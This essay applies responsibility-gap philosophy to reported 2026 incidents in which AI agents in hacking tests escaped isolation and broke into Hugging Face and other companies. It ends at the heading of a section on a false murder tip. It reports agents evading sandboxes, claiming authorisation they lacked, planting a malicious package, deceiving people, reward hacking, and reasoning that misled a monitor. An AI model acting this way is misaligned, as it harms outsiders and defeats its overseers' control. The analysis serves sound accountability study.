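The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

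The alert of 27 June is the hardest event for OpenAI to explain. It reached the responders responsible for acting on it two weeks before the break-in. They identified the test that caused it and found that the test's agents were using a shared service to pass messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. They may have had a decent reason, since a test of hacking skill is bound to set off alarms designed to detect hackers. But when OpenAI's leaders decided what to do in July, they did not understand the significance of what the responders had found.

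The restart on 7 July looks more careful. By then the staff had found a serious compromise, repaired it and reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had closed only one way out. An agent that looks for ways out can find another, and these agents did so within a day.

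Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests, according to a New York Times article that also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no new protections followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them.

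OpenAI's two August accounts differ by one word on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have". "Could have" implies only that OpenAI was able to act, while "should have" comes close to an admission that it had a duty to. But OpenAI qualifies both statements with "with the benefit of hindsight", and people often say they should have done something when they mean only that they wish they had.

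Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which came after the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI's admissions are still believable, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, but an outside investigator might have found more missed warnings.

### How OpenAI found out

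Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI caught its own agents. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised one of its agents was the source only after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, as reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies, but did not respond when asked which.

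The reported dates of first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face also conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, also based on Reuters, gives 20 July as the date the companies first spoke. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July.

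The technical report explains most of the discrepancy. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own network, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. OpenAI therefore discovered misbehaving agents by itself but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what they had done. The July statement did not clearly distinguish these two discoveries.

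Hugging Face had to stop and investigate the intruder without knowing whose it was. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that it owed Hugging Face an explanation.

### Fewer safeguards and no monitor

OpenAI had deliberately left out the safeguards in customers' versions of its models, because a model that refuses to attack cannot be tested on how well it attacks. AISI switched off safeguards in its Zero Energy test for the same reason. OpenAI's choice left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it. OpenAI later found that giving the model the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

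The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because monitoring a model does not make it perform worse on the test. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

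That estimate is for the system OpenAI was using in August, which it had revised after the incident, knowing what to look for, so the June version might have done worse. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June. The estimate does show that the agents' written reasoning contained the evidence, and that a machine could have read it in time even if no person could.

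### Matthias's argument and the record

Matthias argued that control passes from the maker to a learning machine's training and surroundings. At OpenAI, both belonged to the maker. The model that led the break-in was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents were already using the first message board and reaching the internet. Some training tasks rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which makes a model more likely to do so again. OpenAI did not intend this and found much of it only when it went back over the records. Even so, OpenAI cannot argue, as Matthias's lift manufacturer could, that its machine changed in somebody else's building.

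Matthias is right that nobody could have followed what the agents were doing. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and that 700 of the agents joined in the attack. But the on-call staff could stop the test in June, and the leaders could leave it switched off in July, without reading any of those messages. They controlled whether the agents were running at all, which is the kind of control that Himmelreich attributes to the officer who sends out an autonomous weapon.

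The remaining argument is that people are not responsible for a particular act they could not predict. The agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about, so nobody could have predicted how they would get in. This leaves a responsibility gap if responsibility requires predicting the particular act, but there may be no gap if it is enough that somebody made an earlier decision while knowing roughly what might follow.

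### Tracing the break-in to an earlier choice

Applied to this case, tracing goes as follows.

1. Find the point at which nobody controlled or foresaw the harm. On 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and no one at OpenAI knew.
2. Look for an earlier choice that somebody did control, such as resuming the tests on 7 July.
3. Establish what the people who made that choice knew, or should have known, about the risk.
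4. Ask whether a careful person with that knowledge would have chosen differently. Here, such a person might have kept the tests off for another week, or switched on the monitors first.
5. Check that the harm came from the risk that made the choice careless. If the restart had overloaded a circuit and started a fire, carelessness about the agents would not make anyone to blame for the fire.

The restart was plainly a choice. It risked letting agents get out again, and that risk led to the break-in. Most of the dispute is therefore about what people knew. The leaders can say they did not understand what the message board meant, but whether this excuses them depends on why they did not understand it.

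Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) uses the standard example of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know this was dangerous, but would have known after reading the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure to learn from the later harmful act done in ignorance. The doctor meant well when treating the baby, so any blame has to begin with the failure to read the journal.

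OpenAI ran no monitors on these tests, it did not get the May team's observation to the people who needed it, and nobody followed up the June alert far enough to ask why agents in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the break-in, it first saw the matter mainly as a security problem. It only later attributed the intrusion to models resorting to illegitimate strategies on hard tasks. People who think they have a security problem look for the hole and close it, as the staff did on 5 and 6 July.

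Gideon Rosen's *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance goes back to something they did while knowing it was wrong. That is a demanding standard for blaming anyone for these failures. The team in May perhaps thought it had seen a curiosity, and the on-call staff presumably believed their own advice. The executives come closest to meeting the standard, because two employees had emailed them that monitoring was inadequate and they answered with a release schedule. Even they could reply that they weighed the risk and honestly thought it worth taking.

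Rosen's standard would excuse many people besides OpenAI's staff. The driver who skipped every inspection for three years could escape blame by never having thought about inspections. Rosen accepts that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for anything. Most people would instead say that someone who should have checked is at fault for not checking, and law and ordinary morality treat negligence this way. Anyone who uses Rosen's standard to defend a responsibility gap here is no longer making a claim specific to AI.

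### How much did anyone have to foresee?

Before anyone applied tracing to AI, philosophers had argued about how detailed foresight must be. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself obnoxious because it seems to bring other boys success. Years later, as a manager, he is cruel to his staff when he lays them off, and does not notice. Vargas doubts that a teenager could have foreseen this, so under tracing Jeff seems not to be responsible. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that it was enough that Jeff could foresee treating some people badly at some point because of the character he was choosing, and that he did not have to foresee the layoffs.

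The break-in can also be described in more than one way. Depending on the description, OpenAI's staff might have had to foresee that the models would cheat, that they would leave the test and interfere with other people's systems, or that they would attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI knew that models cheat. Its August post cites its own work from a decade earlier on a program that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI also knew that ExploitGym was very hard. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI let some agents work on it for far longer than its products allow. But most cheating is looking up an answer on a public website or in a file's history. If knowing that models cheat were enough to meet the knowledge condition, a developer would be to blame for every consequence of cheating, however bizarre, and the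 condition would exclude almost nothing.

At the other extreme, probably nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face, though there were clues. Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for test data, and agents had used exposed credentials of its users in May. OpenAI considers the May activity unconnected with the July breach and does not say that its staff noticed it at the time. If responsibility requires foreseeing the specific target, OpenAI's people lacked the necessary knowledge and there is a responsibility gap.

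It would be strange to require knowledge of who the victim would be, though, because that knowledge would not have changed what a careful person did. On 7 July, the sensible precautions were to switch on the monitors and to find out why the agents had broken out before running them again, whether the next victim was going to be Hugging Face, a bank or a bookkeeper. The agents did not single out Hugging Face either. On 9 July, before they got into Hugging Face, they had taken control of an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

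The description in between is that agents would get out and tamper with systems they had no permission to touch. How well people at OpenAI could foresee this changed over time. In late May a team had seen agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have, but reaching a web page is much less serious than breaking into a company, and a defender of the gap could fairly say that this was little warning. By 27 June responders knew that agents were using a shared service to move through OpenAI's network, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken complete control of it. The agents' task was to break into software, they had also broken into software that wasn't part of the task, and some of them had been on the internet. It was easy to foresee by then that they might break into another organization's server.

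So there is probably no responsibility gap over the restart if OpenAI's knowledge counts as a whole. But that knowledge was divided among its staff. The May team had no say in the restart, and the leaders who did have a say did not understand the message board. No single person may have known enough to be seriously at fault. This is the problem of many hands, as in the ferry case.

Erskine argues that organisations can be moral agents. On that view, it seems fair to expect OpenAI to bring together what its own teams know, because it can gather reports, act on them and change its procedures. Failing to do so is the company's fault even if each employee has an excuse. Some people will find that unsatisfying because, as Danaher says, they want a person to blame. They would have to look among those who decided how warnings were passed on inside OpenAI and what the monitors covered. The employees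 who spoke to the New York Times said that the company's president and its chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions. Their account identifies who held authority but does not show that either of them ignored a warning.

### Philosophers who deny the gap or think it harmless

*Responsibility gaps and technology* sorts replies to Matthias into three strategies. Some philosophers argue, as in the tracing argument, that someone does meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Others treat the harm as an accident for which nobody has to be responsible, and a third group would change the conditions. The article also attributes much of the disagreement to an older question, whether we hold people responsible because they already are, or whether the practice of holding them responsible makes them so.

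In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that new technology creates a gap in responsibility. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts, including demands for an explanation, that can extend to new technology. Much of what happened after July fits his account. Hugging Face published what it knew, OpenAI explained itself at length, and outsiders examined the records. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Marcus called for the board to replace OpenAI's management. OpenAI also shut down the model and locked it away, which Tigard could perhaps count as a response to the machine itself.

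Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can answer that even if many people demand answers, there may be no one who is rightly to blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* points out that small children would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them for their mistakes. Those who start from our practice of holding people responsible usually reply that the reaction also has to be fitting. But deciding whether anger at OpenAI's managers is fitting requires asking Matthias's questions about what they knew and what they could have done.

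In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who believe in such gaps to say more exactly when they occur and to explain why they are bad. The first challenge is hard to meet here, because the record contains a human decision at nearly every stage. Anyone who claims there was a gap would have to identify a stage when everyone had acted well, and the only plausible one is the period before late May. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face on 13 May, the day after one of them first left a message for others, OpenAI would have had a much better excuse.

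On the second challenge, Königs does not think the consequences of gaps justify much alarm. OpenAI's conduct partly supports him, since the company paused training, delayed its research and moved staff to safety work without any court first deciding who was to blame. Someone who worries about gaps could reply that Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, which detected the intruder, kept the evidence and had a large public audience. The bookkeeper in the payroll case might never have learned whose agent had crashed her server, and then nobody would have had much reason to improve anything.

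Huzeyfe Demirtas argues instead, in *AI responsibility gap* (2025), that gaps exist but are neither new nor a reason against developing or using AI. Much of the OpenAI record could describe an ordinary industrial accident, in which staff explained away an alarm, a repair addressed the symptom and managers had a deadline. But older equipment did not search for a way around the repair. That difference affects how much care a restart requires, though it does not obviously change who is responsible for taking that care. Demirtas's claim that gaps are unproblematic is weaker. An old problem can still be serious, as the ferry drownings suggest. And even if some harms will inevitably be nobody's fault, it doesn't follow that this was one of them.

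### Missing control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who also deny that responsibility gaps exist, think the search for someone to blame distracts from the real problem. They argue that people should build autonomous machines that pose only a morally acceptable risk, and they say a machine that falls short has a control gap. Their standard is guidance control, which in philosophy means acting in a way that responds to reasons, including moral ones. A machine need not have full guidance control, but it should behave as if it did.

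ExploitGym produced a control gap of this kind. The agents could take over servers at two companies. A few wrote that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but hundreds joined in. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured suggests that much of the missing control was available and that OpenAI had left it out for the test. On this account, OpenAI's mistake was to run agents that had so little control of their own without adding enough external control. Any indirect blame would fall on OpenAI, which designed and ran the system.

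This account explains the danger better than Matthias does, and it would have been useful to someone at OpenAI on 7 July, when there was not yet anyone to blame. It is less helpful for deciding what Hugging Face is owed. A defender of the responsibility gap can still object that it leaves out harm that happens despite every reasonable precaution, but in this case OpenAI did not take every reasonable precaution.

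The account also attributes to the machine a shortfall that was in good part the organisation's. The staff who could have stopped the test in June did not think they had to. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to such warnings, who can stop a test and who may approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts from its new monitors, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm of 27 June was genuine, so under such a rule the on-call staff would have had to stop the test. If they had let it run anyway, it would have been much easier to say who was at fault.

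## Claude attacks real organisations in a wrongly configured test

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. The search began on 23 July 2026, and by the next day staff had found three organisations whose systems a Claude model had broken into during a hacking test. Anthropic reached two of them before it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which had hit real targets.

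OpenAI held every role in its own incident, but here Anthropic, the developer and deployer, shared the operator's job with Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic wrote the agents' instructions, and Irregular built the environment they worked in. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't say which systems were off limits. But the machines could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm knew. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to exploit a flaw to get online.

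In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which dated from January. The July search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |
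| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from it | A real company, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a security firm's leaked credentials | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, looked for others and broke into one company's systems | A simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

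### How the models behaved

Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site. Anthropic later replayed the run, questioning the model at various points. The model claimed authorisation 75% of the time, but when researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. In unaltered replays, it took some action against the site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic's original instructions contained no such prohibition.

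Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. It went on to look for money to buy a phone number so that it could register an account. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms checking new software for malware, which limited the damage. This was luck, since anyone could have downloaded the package during the hour or so it was public.

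In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. But in later replays from the same point, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers told the model that it could give up a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its assigned target was gone.

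The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and used a command meant to end the run. A fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. The model tried to end the run seven more times, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine. The people who built and checked the testing software are partly responsible for the run continuing.

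### From an operational failure to a fault in the model

In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools, and alignment means getting a model to keep to the aims and limits its makers intend. On this explanation, the models mistook real systems for simulated ones because their instructions were misleading. The fault then lies with whoever set up the tests, and Anthropic and Irregular share it.

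A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. By September Anthropic was calling these "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also conceded that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based on what Claude had said it believed.

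The strongest evidence for the new explanation comes from the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received from the systems it touched, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with a real system in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but it rarely did so during the task.

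In another experiment, researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then wrote 88% of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped that plan only when told unmistakably that the machine was on the public internet. These results make it hard to argue that the false instructions alone explain the attack. It is less certain what the model believed, and Anthropic considers its attempts to read the model's internal activity inconclusive.

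Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test in which no permitted route leads to the flag. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These figures don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke them and because the models that wrote that the situation was fake were right this time. Opus 4.7 had a rate of only 22%, even though it had attacked a real company in four separate runs, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model is safe.

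The change of explanation moves responsibility towards the developer. Irregular could have closed the connection, but only Anthropic could train Claude to respond differently to finding one open. Anthropic identified a training decision that probably made matters worse. It had prepared exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them behaved slightly worse in safety tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

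Anthropic controlled that choice, so its responsibility depends on what it knew. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. But it had some weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy, and its tests before release had not shown anything this severe. The choice therefore looks like a poor judgement under uncertainty, and Anthropic seems to deserve some blame for giving convenience too much weight. The choice also does not explain everything that went wrong, since Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning.

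Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to supervise an agent. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation, which made the activity look permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In the OpenAI case the agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing, but an operator who relies on a monitor that reads this reasoning may have much less control than it appears.

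The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain, since a single firm built all four environments. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it also mentions a case that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain that case. The harm in Anthropic's tests required both an open connection and a model that would use it.

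### Many hands at two companies

One person set up the network, another could have checked that it was sealed, a third wrote the instructions, and others decided how to train Mythos 5. Each can blame the others, which is again the problem of many hands, a phrase AIhub credits to the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

People outside an organisation may be unable to find out who did what. Anthropic's July account, for example, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding without explaining who misunderstood what. Even a complete record might not show that any one person was seriously at fault. A technician at Irregular might reasonably have expected Anthropic to test the connection before starting, while an engineer at Anthropic might have expected Irregular, which built the environment, to have tested it already. Each assumption would have been small and forgivable, but together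 they would explain how Claude got into three companies' systems.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* describes one response, which is to hold the group responsible as a group. This worked fairly well for OpenAI, which is a single company. Anthropic and Irregular together are more like Erskine's loose wartime coalition. They have a contract but no common body that can decide, explain or apologise for both, so blame has to go to each firm separately.

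Anthropic partly avoided this difficulty by writing in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In the same sentence, it said that many factors had contributed, so it was promising to repair everything it could, not admitting sole fault. It linked this approach to blameless postmortems, in which engineers study a failure without looking for a culprit. The promise is still useful to the companies that Claude attacked, because they know whom to ask. Accepting responsibility beyond one's own fault raises further questions, as does answering for what someone else has done, which philosophers call vicarious responsibility.

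Anthropic has since clarified who does what. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task is possible, state what is in scope, and monitor the agent as it works. The limits must be given as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. A tester who skips one of these steps will find it harder to say that it was Anthropic's job.

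### Too much responsibility instead of too little

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm caused by AI usually leaves many people responsible, even though the involvement of so many might seem to dilute responsibility until none is left. Kiener uses "responsible" to mean answerable, not culpable. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

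The model case, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every precaution but runs over a child through bad luck. If he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we have failed to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and since he can no longer act on it, he should at least answer to the family.

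Kiener argues that adding more contributors does not reduce each one's responsibility. Suppose two assassins each shoot the same person, and it takes both bullets to kill. Neither can claim to be responsible for only half the death, because a death cannot be divided. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible. Kiener therefore rejects the picture of responsibility as a pie to be divided among the contributors.

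In Anthropic's case, the people who set up the network, wrote the instructions and trained the models all helped to cause the intrusions, and all worked on a dangerous test that obliged them to protect outsiders. Kiener would count them all as answerable to the three companies. Kiener's account is less clear about people who merely failed to check, because it requires a person to have caused the harm and sets aside the question of when an omission counts as a cause. This probably doesn't matter for the two firms, because both also acted when they built the environment and started the agents. It matters more for an employee whose only involvement was not reading a log.

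Abundance creates a practical problem, because the companies cannot question everyone, and picking out a few people seems arbitrary. Kiener presents this as a dilemma, but it looks less severe here. Kiener allows that those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. Anthropic trained the models, commissioned the tests and wrote the instructions, so starting with Anthropic would not be arbitrary.

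A critic can also object that nobody doubted that someone could explain what happened, and that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame. Kiener answers that once people have a fair way to demand explanations from one another, it is unclear what blame would add unless the explanations reveal a fault. Here they did, since Anthropic's own inquiry found checks that both firms had omitted and a training decision that Anthropic regrets. Kiener's account explains well why the victims are entitled to answers, but leaves open how much blame anyone deserves for what those answers revealed.

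### Does the AI add anything to the problem?

Much of this could have happened with a badly tested chemical plant. In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) argues that responsibility gaps from AI are always one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent the AI is. If the AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should think of it as part of a responsible collective. If it cannot bear responsibility, whether or not it is a moral agent, the problem is that of many hands. The longer article *Uncovering the gap* (2025) presents these as mutually exclusive options.

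Hardly anyone would say that Claude can bear responsibility for its intrusions, and Erskine's conditions for moral agency would rule it out. That leaves the many people who contributed. An investigator would list them all and ask what each could have done, without looking for a share of responsibility that belongs to Claude.

Such a list would leave out the biased reasoning itself, which nobody at either firm chose, but it could include people's choices about which tasks to train the model on and which exercises to leave out. The reasoning has no equivalent in a chemical plant, which can't mistake a real warning for part of a drill. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI creates new things for people to be responsible for, such as large databases and training criteria. The reduction therefore seems right about who can be blamed, but it understates how hard the investigator's job is. Anthropic has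 its own training records and still could not say which of its choices produced the behaviour.

### Putting numbers on two missed checks

Computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility and blame, which philosophers have long debated. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a degree of responsibility, based on what actually happened, and a degree of blame, based on what someone believed beforehand.

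A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on that factor. Suppose a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none. One voter's choice would have decided the result only if five of the others had switched sides, making it six to five, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an actual six-to-five win, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1.

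In a simplified version of the Irregular case, the tester and the developer could each have checked whether the connection was open, and either check would have led someone to close it. Neither firm checked, and the agent broke into a stranger's server. A check by the tester would have prevented the break-in without any other change, so *k* is 0 and the tester's omission has a degree of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. By the same reasoning, the developer's omission also has a degree of 1. The two can add up to 2 because the measure shows how closely the outcome depended on each omission and does not divide a fixed amount between them.

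A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose the tester thought there was a 2% chance of an open connection and a 10% chance that the developer would miss it. Suppose also that the agent is certain to attack a real target once connected.

| What the tester thought possible | Probability | Degree of responsibility for not checking |
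|---|---|---|
| The connection is closed | 0.98 | 0 |
| It is open, and the developer notices | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 | 0 |
| It is open, and the developer misses it | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 | 1 |

In the first two situations nobody breaks in, so the tester's omission is responsible for nothing. Only the third adds to the tester's degree of blame, which is 0.002 × 1 = 0.002.

The tester's omission scores 1 for responsibility because the connection was open and the developer missed it, but almost nothing for blame because this seemed so unlikely beforehand. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. After the shooting, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because none of them knew who had the live bullet.

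The tester's low blame score of 0.002 depends heavily on its trust that someone else would check. If it had expected nobody else to check, the score would have been 0.02. A developer who trusted the tester to the same extent would also score 0.002, so two firms that rely on each other can both score as nearly blameless for a harm that either could have prevented. Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, as one would expect of a firm that put great trust in that configuration.

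The measure also uses the tester's actual beliefs, so a tester who never considered that the connection might be open would have a degree of blame of zero. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that legal blame also depends on what a person should have known, and one can recalculate using the beliefs a careful tester would have had. But somebody has to decide what those beliefs are, and most of the argument about OpenAI was over that. The measure also leaves out how much effort the check takes and how large the harm could be. A 0.2% risk of letting an agent into a stranger's database is hard to excuse if the check takes ten minutes and the firm runs thousands of tests.

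Finally, the degree of responsibility does not depend on duty. Claude got into the three organisations with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. If a stronger password would have kept it out of a company's server, that company's failure to set one also has a degree of 1. Few people would hold the victim as responsible as the firms that ran the test. Anthropic and Irregular had an obligation to keep their experiment from reaching outsiders, and Kiener's account, unlike the formula, includes such an obligation as a condition.

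### A proof that accountability is impossible?

These disputes about shares would matter less if no division of responsibility could be satisfactory. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that this is the case for some groups of humans and AI agents. The theorem starts from four conditions that a fair division should meet.

- Only those who had a causal effect on an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
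- Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one person or agent has a share above some minimum.
- All the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies when humans and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each member's actions influence the next and the last member's influence the first. An agent's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *L* be the lowest score among the agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. If *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division meets all four conditions.

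Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so outsiders bear no responsibility for them. Each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *L*, and so can bear at most that share of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most *n*(1 − *L*), which is less than 1 whenever *L* is above the threshold. For example, in a loop of three with *L* at 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, for a total of 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

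The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what it decides for itself. The second is that those who affect an outcome are exactly those who can foresee it to some degree. The third is that the loop settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they say this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

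The theorem describes Anthropic's tests poorly. Its first assumption is plausible enough for a language model that follows some instructions and improvises the rest, but the tests had no loop of the kind it requires. Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run without a human taking a turn, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be assigned when there is no loop, however autonomous the agents are. The theorem also doesn't fit the wider loop in which staff study the results of a test, retrain the model and test it again. It assumes a fixed pattern of influence within the period under study, and Claude had broken into the companies long before anyone at Anthropic read the results.

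The theorem's treatment of outsiders fits this case even less well. The proof needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, and an appendix argues that every loop produces one, but that follows only if no outsider feeds anything into the loop. Here, the person who left the connection open would be outside any loop drawn around Claude's work, and without that person's action the exercise would have been harmless instead of leading to three intrusions. The second assumption is that nobody causes something they could not foresee, which is the situation that worried Matthias in the first place. In this case, whoever misunderstood the arrangement may have helped to cause the harm without foreseeing it at all.

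The condition on foresight is doubtful even apart from AI. In the worked example, it would limit the tester's share of responsibility to 0.002, and a developer with similar beliefs to the same. Their shares could then total only 0.004, not the required 1, even though the example contains no loop. The condition would also leave most of the responsibility for a drunk driver's crash unassigned, since any single drunken journey will probably end safely. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the foresight of everyone who contributed always adds up to at least 1, which is plainly untrue of rare accidents.

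Kiener would object to the last condition instead, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The proof fails without that condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that it also fails if a whole group can be the cause for which responsibility is due. The theorem would better fit a security team whose analysts respond to an agent's alerts while the agent adapts to their responses, many times an hour, though even there someone outside that loop decided what the agent could disconnect.

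## A false murder tip and other acts towards real people

In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude reached real companies through a connection left open by mistake. In two other tests that July, the people in charge deliberately put the agents online. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder, and others tried to trick strangers into running malicious code.

Neither incident did much damage, so there is little to compensate, but the organisations behind the agents still owed people an answer. In practice, answerability involves finding out what the agent did, telling the people affected, explaining how it happened, and putting right whatever can be put right. Finding out is easy to overlook, but the other three depend on it.

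### The Philadelphia tip

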